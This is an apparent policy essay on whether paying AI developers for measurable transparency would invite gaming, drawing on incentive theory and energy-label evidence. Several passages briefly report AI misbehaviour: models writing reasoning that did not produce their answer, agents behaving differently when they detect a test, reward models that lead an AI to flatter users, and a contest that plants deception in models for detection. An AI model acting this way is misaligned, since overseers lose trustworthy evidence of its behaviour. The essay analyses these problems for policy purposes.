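# Would paying AI developers for measurable transparency lead them to game the measure?

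## What a transparency subsidy would pay for, and what counts as gaming it

A transparency subsidy is public money that rewards AI developers for making their systems easier for outsiders to learn about or understand. It can be a tax credit, a grant, a prize, or a preference in government purchasing. The idea is a response to how hard these systems are to understand. Engineers train a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, rather than writing it line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well, and nobody can tell just by looking at the finished weights why the model gives one answer rather than another. Researchers try to explain this through interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its outputs.

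Developers already have some incentive to do this work, but perhaps not enough. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* describes research on security and responsible development as a positive externality, a benefit to people other than the one who pays for it. A company that learns to detect deception in its models makes the public safer but may earn nothing from it. Haykel points to OpenAI, which in 2023 promised a fifth of its computing budget to a new safety team and disbanded the team less than a year later. A subsidy would lower the cost of keeping such promises.

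To award the subsidy, a government needs something it can check. A transparency measure is any number or grade meant to show how well outsiders can know or understand an AI system. The public hopes to buy real insight, meaning understanding that lets someone correctly predict, detect or fix what a model does. Gaming means raising a measure without a matching rise in what it should track, and a developer will be tempted to do it wherever raising the measure is easier than improving understanding. Governments have had this problem with other grades, such as energy labels. It is more complicated in AI because people use the word "transparency" for at least three different things.

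### Disclosure, internals and visible reasoning

The simplest of these is disclosure, meaning what a company publishes about its product, such as where the training data came from, which risks it tested for and what it forbids users to do. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which publicly scores AI developers, measures this. Anyone with a checklist can do the same without access to the model.

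Understanding a model's internals is a separate and much harder matter. The U.S. Senate's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that Senators Maggie Hassan and Jim Banks introduced that December, defines interpretability as "the degree to which humans are able to accurately understand" how a model makes decisions and how its outputs respond to a change in its inputs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, has a fuller definition that includes how far people can identify the causes of unexpected, harmful or deceptive behaviour. Both definitions contain the word "accurately", so a convincing but wrong explanation would not count under either. A good measure would therefore have to check explanations against what the model does rather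 than rely on readers' approval.

Then there is visible reasoning, also called the chain of thought, which is the text that many models write while working out an answer. It is readable if a person can follow it, and faithful if it reflects the computation that actually led to the answer. It can be readable without being faithful. For example, if someone accidentally leaves the solution to a maths problem in the question, the model might copy it and then write a tidy derivation that played no part in reaching the answer. The derivation would show a reader one way to solve the problem, but not how the model got its answer.

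Progress on one of these does not necessarily bring progress on the others. A company could publish two hundred pages about a model whose internals nobody understands, or have excellent tools for studying its own models and tell no one. Policy documents nevertheless use "transparency" for all of them. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a memo from the technology advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, has a research category called "Transparency" that consists of interpretability and explainability. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) instructs US agencies on a "minimum threshold" for transparency, which is a list of documents. A law that paid for "transparency" without specifying which kind would probably get disclosure, because it is the cheapest.

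### What the money would follow

A government can pay for what a developer spends, documents it hands over, a score, or a demonstrated result. Existing proposals cover all four options, each of which has its own weakness.

The best-known plan to subsidize spending is the tax credit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation. Developers would get a 25% credit for research in eight areas: governance, security, safety, bias and fairness, alignment (making AI systems act in line with human values), transparency, data privacy, and collaboration between people and AI. To qualify, they would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish their findings (with redactions for security) and maintain a public policy on how they handle serious risks. The credit would lapse after ten years, partly to force a review of whether it had worked. The group set out to press Republicans in Congress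 to include the credit in the 2025 budget package, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). Interpretability falls under only one of the eight areas, so a company could claim the whole credit without spending anything on it.

Haykel gives the example of a fictional developer called Matrix, which has $1 billion in pre-tax income and $40 million in qualifying research. Haykel treats a quarter of the research spending, $10 million, as income on which Matrix owes no tax, whereas a tax credit normally comes straight off the tax bill. At the US federal corporate rate of 21%, the exemption saves Matrix $2.1 million, about 5 cents per dollar of research. An ordinary credit would save it the full $10 million, or 25 cents per dollar. The risk of gaming depends partly on which version Congress would be voting on, because a company will put more effort into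 qualifying for the larger sum.

The example also oddly applies the 25% to all $40 million of research rather than only to the increase over the previous year. If the law worked that way, a company that spent exactly $40 million last year would get no benefit for spending the same amount this year, but the full benefit for spending one dollar more.

The obvious way to find that extra dollar is to relabel ordinary research. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Interpretability accounted for 24% of them. The largest group, at 39%, concerned better ways of training models on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained towards the ones they prefer. This method began as a safety technique, but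 it also makes a chatbot more helpful and so easier to sell. Delaney and colleagues see "no clear boundary" between research on safety and research on capabilities. A company that would train its chatbot this way anyway could record the salaries as "alignment" spending and claim a quarter of them back.

The rule that spending must rise gives little protection in the first year, because companies can reclassify existing work into a qualifying category and make it look like growth. The duty to publish helps more, since outsiders can see what the money bought, but they can't tell from the publications whether the company would have done the same research without the credit.

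Research grants also pay for work rather than its outcome, and China's government funds explainable AI this way. CSET's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program*, a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the basic principles of deep learning, new methods that are explainable and need less labelled data, and applications in the sciences as problems for scientists to work on. The list doesn't include an explainability score. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called AI Forge in 2026, with interpretability as one of its three subjects. Its projects last up to a year and cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more, according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. Because universities lead the projects, AI developers have little to game, but they also have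 little reason to change how they build their own models.

The US government already ties payment for AI to documentation. In a December 2025 memorandum, Vought, the White House budget director, told federal agencies to request an acceptable-use policy, summary "cards" describing the model, system or data, user guides, and a channel for user feedback from anyone selling them a language model. Agencies should also make these requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can end a vendor's contract if it refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum is meant to keep ideological bias out of government AI and does not cover interpretability. Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. They may ask for the vendor's own benchmark scores on bias and accuracy, but the memorandum sets no minimum score.

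South Korea gives a preference instead of setting a condition. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, an AI law in force since January 2026 requires government buyers to give priority to "high-impact" systems whose effect on fundamental rights has been assessed in advance. High-impact systems include those used in health care, hiring and lending, according to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation of the law's opening. Shin & Kim describes the preference as depending on whether a system has an assessment, and mentions no standard for the assessment's quality.

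A developer can easily game a document requirement by filling in every heading of a model card while telling the reader almost nothing. Under the American rules, Vought accepts "a general inbox" as the feedback channel, so a vendor with an email address that nobody reads would meet the wording.

**No government yet bases payments on an interpretability score.** The closest thing to a plan for doing so is *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research organisation. It recommends grants, prizes, tax credits for companies that do interpretability research and for businesses that adopt interpretable systems, and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product that does not exist yet if somebody makes it. It also recommends that agencies prefer interpretable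 AI in high-stakes uses by counting ignorance of a system's inner workings as part of its cost.

That preference requires a ranking of systems by interpretability, and so would any tax credit for adopters, since someone has to decide which products qualify. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that defining such a ranking is "currently challenging" and that standard metrics may be premature. It also doubts that company disclosures would be enough to build one. Under the U.S. House of Representatives draft, a federal centre would support voluntary guidelines for measuring interpretability, among other things. That work might eventually produce a score that a subsidy could use.

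How a developer would game a score depends on the score. For example, a subsidy might be based on the share of a model's internal components for which an automated tool can write a description that human raters find plausible. A developer could then adjust the tool to write the sort of description raters like, which would raise the score without helping anyone predict the model's behaviour. DARPA's research agenda *AI Forge* (2026) warns of this risk, saying that automating explanations may produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much.

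The remaining option is to pay for demonstrated results. Schmidt Sciences, a private funder, is organising a contest in which some teams set up deceptive behaviour in language models and others try to expose it with interpretability tools. The second group does not know in advance what it is looking for. This is close to what this report calls a planted-fault test, in which investigators must find a flaw deliberately put into a model. Finding the flaw is itself a small piece of real insight into the model, much more than a budget line or a model card provides.

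The similar-sounding prize in the U.S. Senate bill would instead depend on a panel's opinion, and the bill does not require anyone to find anything in a model. The Secretary of Homeland Security would set the judging criteria after considering how broadly a submission's principles apply, its practical value in high-risk uses, and how likely it is to create standards. The bill authorises only $10 million over five fiscal years for this prize and another on resistance to attacks combined. As of May 2026, the bill had not moved since its introduction, according to the American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*.

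Developers can game demonstrated results too. A developer that learns what kind of flaw the examiners tend to plant can build a detector that finds only that kind. The results can also mislead when the developer isn't trying to game them. DARPA notes that capable AI agents can learn that they are in a test environment and behave differently there, which makes the results a poor guide to how they behave in use.

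### Goodhart's law, and the steps from improvement to fraud

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers rely on it for control. Officials had counted on a steady link between the money supply, incomes and interest rates, but it broke down in the early 1970s, soon after they began to base policy on it. The wording most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audits of British universities.

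This could happen in AI with model cards. While no reward depends on them, the companies that publish detailed cards are probably the ones that did the testing and have something to report, so a long card is decent evidence of careful work. Once a contract depends on the card, every vendor writes a long one, and the buyer can learn very little from its length. However, Strathern's version is too absolute to guide policy. A measure can lose some of its value under pressure and still be a worthwhile basis for payment, and how much it loses will depend on the easiest way to raise the score.

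When payment depends on a measure, developers might respond in ways that differ in honesty and call for different remedies.

| Step | What the developer does | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Makes the system easier to understand, and the measure rises as a result | Builds a tool that lets outside engineers trace a model's wrong drug dosages to their cause and correct them |
| Test preparation | Works on what the test covers and neglects the rest | Tunes an interpretability tool to a public benchmark until it excels there, with no gain on other models |
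| Relabelling | Gives existing work a new name | Moves the team that trains the chatbot on human feedback into the "alignment" budget |
| Falsification | Supplies false data or makes false claims | Presents results from a small, specially prepared model as results for the model it sells |

Everything below the first row is gaming. Some of it is also surface compliance, meaning gaming that meets the letter of a requirement but adds little or no real insight. Relabelling and the unread inbox are surface compliance, and so is test preparation when nothing carries over to other models. Often something does carry over, since engineers who spend a year on a benchmark may learn things that help them elsewhere. The line between the first two rows is therefore blurred, and a developer may not know which side its own work falls on.

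The rows are ordered from honest to dishonest, not by how much they cost the public. A company that relabels a whole department could take more public money than one that invents a single test result. If the first company described its work truthfully to the tax authority, penalties for fraud would apply only to the second. To limit lawful gaming, a government has to rely on what it chooses to measure and how it pays.

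## What economic theory predicts

Economists treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here the government) wants an agent (the developer) to do work but can't see everything the agent does. Early models usually gave the agent a single task. In those models, the main drawback of paying for results was that results depend partly on luck, and cautious agents dislike risking their income on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Paying for the measured tasks then also draws the agent's attention away from the others.

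Their leading example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters of the idea expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the test picks up, and thinking skills, which it doesn't. If luck plays no part in the scores, the best bonus per point is:

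bonus = (value of basic skills) − (value of thinking skills) × (thinking-skills effort lost per unit of extra basic-skills effort)

For example, suppose a unit of effort on basic skills is worth 1, a unit on thinking skills is worth 2, and the teacher drops a quarter of a unit on thinking skills for each extra unit on basic skills. The best bonus is then 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, half of what basic skills are worth. If the teacher dropped more than half a unit, the best bonus would be negative, and the school would do better to discourage test preparation. But when work on one task makes the other easier, the bonus should exceed the direct value of the measured task. For instance, a developer that has to test its model to fill in a model card may learn something useful.

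Some evidence suggests that real employers behave as the model predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies choosing between employing their own salespeople and using independent agents on commission. The best predictor of a company employing its own salespeople was the difficulty of measuring each person's sales.

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that paying agents for something other than what the principal wants will generally lead them to do the wrong mix of things, even if they don't mind risk. How good the best contract can be depends on how closely the measure follows the principal's objective. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, described performance measures by two properties, distortion and risk. A test with five planted faults would be risky, since a good team could score badly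 by chance. A count of how many of a model's million components have plausible descriptions would involve very little luck but might be badly distorted. A government could reduce the risk by making the test longer, but collecting more of the same data wouldn't remove distortion.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer can spend effort on real insight, *g*, or on surface work, *s*, which raises the score without improving anyone's understanding. The transparency measure is

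*M* = *ag* + *bs*

where *a* is the number of points that a unit of real effort adds and *b* the number that a unit of surface effort adds. The developer's cost is (*g*² + *s*²)/2, so each kind of work gets more expensive as the developer does more of it, but neither makes the other more expensive. The government pays *p* per point. A unit of real effort is worth 1 to the public and a unit of surface effort is worth nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention this kind of case in a footnote. When manipulating the measure wastes resources, they write, the best incentive balances that waste against the real work it encourages.

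The developer's profit from the subsidy is *p*(*ag* + *bs*) − (*g*² + *s*²)/2. The next unit of real effort earns *pa* and costs *g*, so the developer keeps going until *g* = *pa*. In the same way, *s* = *pb*. The score is therefore *pa*² from real work plus *pb*² from surface work, and the false share of the measured gain is

*b*²/(*a*² + *b*²)

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the false share is 4/5, or 80%. Each unit of surface work adds twice as many points as a unit of real work, and the developer does twice as much of it, so it accounts for four times as many points. The payment *p* doesn't appear in the formula, so paying less would not reduce the false share.

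Paying less does reduce the waste, however. The payment itself is a transfer, meaning that it moves money from taxpayers to the developer without creating or destroying any value. What remains is the value of the real effort minus the cost of both kinds of effort:

net benefit = *pa* − *p*²(*a*² + *b*²)/2

The value grows in proportion to the payment, but the cost grows with its square, so paying does net good only up to a point. The best payment is *a*/(*a*² + *b*²), and the net benefit falls to zero at twice that level. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the best payment is 0.2 and any payment above 0.4 does net harm.

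| *b* (points per unit of surface effort) | Payment per point | Real effort | Surface effort | Score | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 (the best) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 (the best) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The third row shows what happens if the government ignores gaming and pays the full value of real effort for each point. The score reaches 5.0, but the country is worse off than with no subsidy.

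In the last row, the government introduces checks that cut *b* from 2 to 0.5, for example by testing developers on items they haven't seen. The best payment rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the net benefit from 0.1 to 0.4, so the checks are worth having if they cost less than 0.3. Real effort is four times as high as in the first row, but the score is 1.0 in both, so an official who looked only at scores would think the checks had no effect.

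The best payment also has a simple interpretation. In the first row, a score of 1.0 comes with real effort worth 0.2, so each point is worth 0.2 on average, which is exactly the best price. The same is true in the last row, where each point is worth 0.8. **The government should pay for a point what a point turns out to be worth after gaming.**

At the best price, then, the public pays as much as it gets, and the whole net benefit is the developer's profit. Some of this profit might reach customers through lower prices, which the economists Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee have studied for cars. Treating the payment as a transfer makes the subsidy look better than it is, because it leaves out the cost of raising the tax. If raising a dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 30 cents, for instance by discouraging work, then the best price with *b* = 2 falls from 0.2 to 0.125, and the net benefit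 falls from 0.1 to about 0.06.

### When real and surface work compete

The example assumes that surface work takes nothing away from real work. That is plausible if a communications team writes the model card while researchers study the model, but not if the same few engineers do both. The second case can be represented by a cost of (*g* + *s*)²/2, which depends only on total effort. The developer then puts all its effort into whichever activity earns more points. **If *b* is larger than *a*, that activity is surface work.** The developer chooses *g* = 0 and *s* = *pb*, and society loses *p*²*b*²/2. Even the cautious payment of 0.2 now causes a net loss of 0.08, and the best payment is zero.

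If *b* is smaller than *a*, all the effort is real. With *a* = 1, a payment of 1 per point then produces a net benefit of 0.5, the same as if gaming were impossible. So checks that lower *b* from 2 to 1.5 don't lead to any real work, while checks that lower it from 1.1 to 0.9 make all the effort real.

Most companies probably fall between these two cases. If the cost is (*g*² + *s*²)/2 + *cgs*, where *c* runs from 0 (separate teams do the two kinds of work) to 1 (the same people do both), real effort disappears once *c* reaches *a*/*b*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, this happens at *c* = 0.5, so real effort can disappear even when the two kinds of work only partly compete for the same people.

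In these examples, the developer does no real work without a subsidy, but AI companies already do some interpretability research for their own reasons, and a subsidy could displace it. Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate this with a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The builder doesn't mind working up to some number of hours and, on a fixed fee, will divide those hours however the homeowner asks. With any bonus for finishing on time, the builder puts all those hours into finishing on time. The homeowner therefore does better with a fixed fee than with any bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

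Something similar happened in English hospitals in the 2000s, when the government set a target for waiting times in emergency departments. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recounts that some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to find extra emergency staff. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of surveyed patients said they were. A subsidized AI company might likewise raise its score by moving researchers from studying deception, which the score doesn't reflect, to writing component descriptions.

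The builder example seems to favour fixed research grants over payment by score. I think this holds for university researchers, who mostly want to do the work anyway. The argument is less convincing for an AI company. Unlike the builder, who has no preference about how to spend the day, a company wants to sell products and may spend a fixed grant on research that helps it do so.

### When a second measure helps

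Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when a scoring rule can get people to do real work. They assume that effort moves freely between activities, as in the competing case above. They show that a rule that rewards higher measures can induce real work unless the agent can replace an hour of it with less than an hour of other work and score at least as well on every measure. With a single measure, *a*/*b* hours of surface work replace an hour of real work, so no such rule can induce real work when *b* is larger than *a*.

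Adding a second measure can make honest work more rewarding than gaming. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. If the teacher grades only the test or only the homework, the student gains most by cheating or copying, respectively. But matching an hour of studying on both scores would take 80 minutes, 40 of cheating and 40 of copying. If each score counts for half the grade, studying adds 2 points an hour to the grade, while cheating or copying adds 1.5.

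If the test counted for 80% of the grade, cheating would earn 2.4 points an hour, more than studying would. At these constant rates, studying earns the most only if the test counts for between a third and two thirds of the grade. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, no weighting would work, because 48 minutes of cheating and copying would achieve as much as an hour of studying.

Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics because gaming them all at once is harder. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result implies that this approach works only if real work raises several measures together and no low-effort trick does the same. An AI subsidy could combine a planted-fault test with a test of whether the developer's explanations predict how the model responds to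 new inputs. A developer that understands the model should do well on both, while a detector for one familiar kind of fault would help only with the first. But a developer that obtained the items for both tests in advance could raise both scores without understanding the model.

Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if any rule of this kind can induce the desired work, a simple weighted sum of the measures can. A government that can't find good weights therefore shouldn't expect a more elaborate formula to help. The proof covers only rules under which a higher score always earns more, so it doesn't apply to a threshold subsidy, which pays in full above a set line and nothing below it. The logic of substitution still applies, though, because a developer that only wants to reach the line will also choose the cheapest way to get there. They also doubt that keeping the rule secret would help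 much, because people can infer a lot from its decisions and insiders would have an advantage.

The choice of measure also depends on where the developer's interests differ from the public's. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studied a regulator who can see only a simple summary of a lender's complex credit-scoring model. The paper simulated such a lender with data on more than 200,000 borrowers. Without regulation, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. When the regulator used a general-purpose explanation tool, which summarises a model's average behaviour, the gap fell to 0.9 points. With a tool that focused on differences between groups, it fell almost to zero. Requiring a model simple enough to be fully understood narrowed the gap by only 1 point and made the predictions considerably worse.

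This is a reason not to pay developers for how well they can explain their models on average. Most of what a language model does is harmless, so a developer could explain 95% of it and leave out the deception that the public most wants to know about. However, the regulators in the simulation knew which conflict of interest to look for, and real regulators may not know what to look for in a new AI system.

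### Which requirements a regulator can enforce

Subsidies usually come with eligibility rules, and some rules cannot be enforced perfectly through incentives. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann et al., 2026) considers a regulator who can observe only a model's outputs. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on how its model performs. A subsidy works the same way if applying costs money and the payment depends on a test. Ideally, all compliant providers and no others would expect to earn more than the fee.

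Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme exists exactly when the set of non-compliant behaviours is "credal", meaning closed and convex. A behaviour here is the pattern of evidence that a model produces, such as how often it is right for each group of users. The set is closed if it includes its boundary, and convex if any random mixture of two non-compliant patterns is also non-compliant.

A rule about the worst-served group fails this condition. A provider can pass it by mixing two models that both break it. For example, a medical chatbot might have to answer more than 70% of questions correctly in English and more than 70% in Spanish. The provider has two models. One is right 90% of the time in English and 60% in Spanish, and the other is the reverse, so both fail. If the provider sends each question to one of the two at random, the service is right 75% of the time in both languages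 and passes, although neither model has improved.

No licence can solve this, because a licence's expected value for the mixture is the average of its expected values for the two models. If neither model can recover the fee, then the mixture can't, and an honest provider whose single model is right 75% of the time in both languages can't either, because its evidence looks identical to the mixture's. The regulator therefore has to admit at least one lopsided model or turn away the honest provider.

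Checklists generally have the same problem, because a provider that fails any single item is non-compliant. A subsidy that required passing both the planted-fault test and the prediction test would be a checklist. A developer with two tools, each good at only one test, could alternate between them.

Rules based on averages are enforceable, because mixing two failing models can never produce a passing one. But if the chatbot only needs to average more than 70% across the two languages, both lopsided models would pass with 75%, even though each serves one group of patients badly. Singh and colleagues suggest either weighting the groups or treating every mixture of non-compliant models as non-compliant. The second option closes the loophole but also excludes the honest provider.

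I don't think this result is a reason for governments to give up on worst-group rules. The proof concerns licences whose value depends on one draw of evidence, such as the answer to one question. A regulator that based its decision on a thousand answers in each language could estimate the two accuracies separately, reject both lopsided models and accept the honest one. The mixture would still pass, but its users would get the right answer 75% of the time in either language. Whether that counts as gaming depends on what the rule is for. Passing the mixture might be acceptable if the rule is meant to ensure accuracy, but it would be a poor result for a subsidy meant to improve understanding of each model.

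Singh and colleagues also tested a licence on models that classify photos of birds. In the training photos, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so an ordinary model often relied on the background. The regulator treated that model, random guessing and all mixtures of the two as non-compliant. With a fee of 15 and a maximum licence value of 250, a developer submitting the ordinary model never recovered the fee, while one submitting a model trained to do well on its worst-performing group received the maximum. This was a fairly easy test because the regulator had defined non-compliance using the same model it needed to detect.

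The theory also assumes that providers maximise their expected profit and don't coordinate. Since the regulator sees only outputs, it can't directly enforce rules about a model's internals. A subsidy for interpretability would therefore have to pay for observable evidence of understanding, such as a prediction that proves right or a planted fault that the developer finds.

### The numbers that theory cannot supply

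The values of *a* and *b* in the worked example are invented. A government that knew *a* and *b* could use the theory to work out what it should do, but the theory doesn't give their values for any real measure of AI transparency.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to the training of AI systems. The agent is the AI, and the measure is often a reward model, a program that grades the AI's answers. Engineers can inspect this program, so they can calculate how much it rewards each quality of an answer and compare this with how much people value that quality. If the program gives too much weight to pleasing the user and too little to accuracy, engineers can predict before release that the AI will flatter people. A government can't inspect a company in this way, because the number of points a developer can gain from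 surface work depends on tricks that its staff may not have thought of yet.

If the government underestimates *b*, it can pay so much that the program does net harm. Suppose that real and surface work don't compete and the government pays 0.8 per point, believing that its checks have cut *b* to 0.5. If *b* is actually 2, the result is a net loss of 0.8. The opposite mistake, paying 0.2 when *b* is 0.5, still produces a net benefit of 0.175, though 0.4 was possible. If the two values of *b* are equally likely, the best payment is 0.32, well below 0.5, the midpoint between 0.2 and 0.8. This is a good reason to start with low payments and raise them as evidence comes in. But if the two kinds of work compete and *b* exceeds *a*, even a low payment does harm. *b* may also rise over time as developers learn how the measure works.

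In the worked example, the best price for a point is the average value of the real work behind it. A government could try to estimate this by giving a small random sample of subsidized developers a more expensive test that is harder to game, to see how much of the measured improvement is real. If 80% of the improvement is false, as in the example, the price should be a fifth of what a point earned entirely through real work would be worth.

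They would still have to decide how much a point earned honestly is worth. The example sets the value of a unit of real effort at 1, but a real programme would need a dollar figure for something like learning that a widely used model deceives its users. That figure is an input to the incentive models, and it depends on how much harm the discovery would prevent.

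## Energy labels and home insulation subsidies: sales data, covert tests and audits

Nobody has measured *a* and *b* for an AI transparency measure, but there is good evidence on similar questions in energy efficiency. Governments have graded appliances and houses for decades and tied money to the grades. A laboratory can retest a refrigerator after its maker reports a figure, and an inspector can examine a wall after it is insulated.

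### Products that stop at the line

Suppose a label requires refrigerators to use 20% less electricity than the legal limit. If companies care about the label, they will improve models that would otherwise have fallen just short, leaving a cluster of models at 20% and a gap just below it. Economists call this pattern bunching. If companies ignored the label, the number of models on sale would change smoothly with efficiency.

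To measure the pile, a researcher fits a smooth curve to the number of models at levels far from the line and uses it to estimate how many there would be at and just below the line without the label. For example, if the line is at 20%, the curve might give 30 models at each of 17%, 18%, 19% and 20%. If the market actually has 5, 5, 5 and 105, there are 75 extra models at the line and 75 missing from just below it.

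A cluster of products right at a label's threshold can have an innocent cause, such as a common type of compressor that happens to cut energy use by 20%. But if the government changes the threshold and the cluster moves with it, the label is almost certainly responsible.

Energy Star is a voluntary US government label for efficient products. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) examines full-size refrigerators on sale in the United States from 2003 to 2011. To qualify for the label, a refrigerator at first had to use at least 10% less electricity than the federal limit for its size and type. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raised this to 15% in 2004 and 20% in 2008. Throughout the period, most models either just met the federal limit or just met the Energy Star requirement. Manufacturers began selling models that met each new requirement in the year EPA announced it. After it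 took effect, they dropped the models that no longer qualified. Individual manufacturers tended to sell both kinds of model, so the two clusters were not the result of some companies being greener than others.

Much of this was real improvement, at least according to the manufacturers' figures. Refrigerators that met the 20% requirement used an average of 504 kilowatt-hours a year, 18% less than the 615 used by models that never qualified. They used less even though they were slightly larger and more likely to have an ice maker. But some efficient models would have existed without the label, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference the label caused.

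The label did much less to raise efficiency above the label's requirement. Houde found few models that exceeded the requirement unless EPA had announced a stricter one. Buyers who look only for the label don't reward a manufacturer for exceeding the requirement. Manufacturers may also hold back better designs so that the regulator doesn't learn what they can do and raise the requirement.

A refrigerator that truly meets the requirement saves 20%, so a company that stops there isn't gaming the measure. But a company that could cheaply reach 30% has no reason to do so, and one that can only manage 15% has no reason to go beyond the legal minimum. A subsidy for AI developers who can explain, say, 80% of a model's behaviour would probably have the same effect.

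The requirement also allowed more electricity for larger refrigerators and for those with ice makers. A household that replaced a small uncertified refrigerator with a large certified one could therefore use more electricity. An AI measure that adjusted for a model's size or complexity would create the same danger, because a developer could meet a looser standard with a model that people understand less well.

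### What the label is worth to a seller

A label can be valuable to a company even without a subsidy. When the EPA raised the refrigerator requirement in April 2008, 1,193 of the 2,752 models at one large retailer lost their certification, although the refrigerators themselves had not changed. Their list prices fell by about 2% to 6% relative to other models, and their prices in shops by about 1% to 3%, mostly because the other models became more expensive. Houde combined this event with two other comparisons and estimated that the label added 1% to 6% to a refrigerator's price.

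This closely matched Houde's earlier estimate that buyers were willing to pay $16 to $75 for the label. Some buyers treated the label as a simple yes or no, ignored the separate label that estimates running costs, and would pay far more for certification than they could expect to save on electricity. An official badge for "interpretable AI" might similarly attract customers who never look at the evidence behind it. A government deciding how much to pay per point should count the extra revenue from these customers as part of the developer's incentive to game the score.

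Kesselring (2025), in *Energy labels in the European Union*, studied washing machines, whose labels have several classes rather than a single pass mark. Sales were heavily concentrated around the class boundaries because both manufacturers and buyers responded to the label. Kesselring found no price premium for machines with better grades and attributes this to competition between manufacturers.

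The European label also led to a new group of machines at the highest boundary. This is some evidence that several grades can get companies to improve more than a single grade can, although companies still tended to stop at a boundary. Kesselring interprets the pattern as a sign that buyers pay little attention to differences within a class and respond more to the letter on the label than to the energy use behind it.

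Topten (2015), a European project that tracks efficient appliances, reported that washing machines with good energy grades had sold well, but that the link between those grades and low energy use was unclear. One likely reason is that the label at the time rated energy use relative to capacity, so a machine with a bigger drum could get a better grade while using just as much electricity as a smaller one.

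The European Union reset its energy label scale in 2021, intending to leave the best classes empty at first to give companies something to aim for. More than 40% of washing machine models were already in the top two classes that spring, according to *Energy efficiency of consumer electronics and household appliances in the European Union*. No dishwasher models were in the top class. A subsidy for reaching the second-best class would have paid washing machine manufacturers largely for designs they already had. Officials could easily make the same mistake with AI, since developers know more than they do about which scores developers can already reach.

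### When only the paperwork improves

Houde's efficiency figures came from the manufacturers. A cluster of models at the threshold could therefore mean that companies improved their refrigerators, or only that they improved the numbers they reported. Someone has to test the products to find out which.

Goeschl (2019) made this comparison in *Cold case* for 212 refrigeration appliances sold in Europe before and after the EU label was introduced. Manufacturers certify their own appliances under the label, but Goeschl also had results from independent tests. The manufacturers' scores bunched at the class boundaries, while the independent scores did not. If companies had caused the bunching by redesigning their appliances, it should have appeared in both sets of scores.

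Under the label, manufacturers understated the average model's energy consumption by at least 13%, with the largest understatements clustered at the boundaries. Well over half of the discrepancy was systematic rather than random error. Before the label, there was no bunching and much less understatement. Goeschl concludes that the label plausibly led manufacturers to misreport. The scores can't show intent, though, and a manufacturer can lawfully choose the most favourable conditions a test allows, as carmakers have done with official fuel ratings.

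An understatement of 13% can account for most of a claimed energy saving. Suppose a manufacturer reports that a refrigerator uses 80% of the legal limit, and this figure is 13% too low. The refrigerator actually uses 92% of the limit, so it saves 8% rather than 20%, and **three fifths of the claimed saving is false**. Anyone paying for the saving would pay two and a half times the intended price per unit of energy saved.

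Goeschl's result is a reason to be cautious about the American data, but it doesn't show that American manufacturers did the same. They reported under different rules, and some tested their competitors' products. Houde mentions only a small number of refrigerators that lost their certification in 2010 because the manufacturers had used a faulty test procedure that underestimated energy consumption.

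### A covert test of Energy Star

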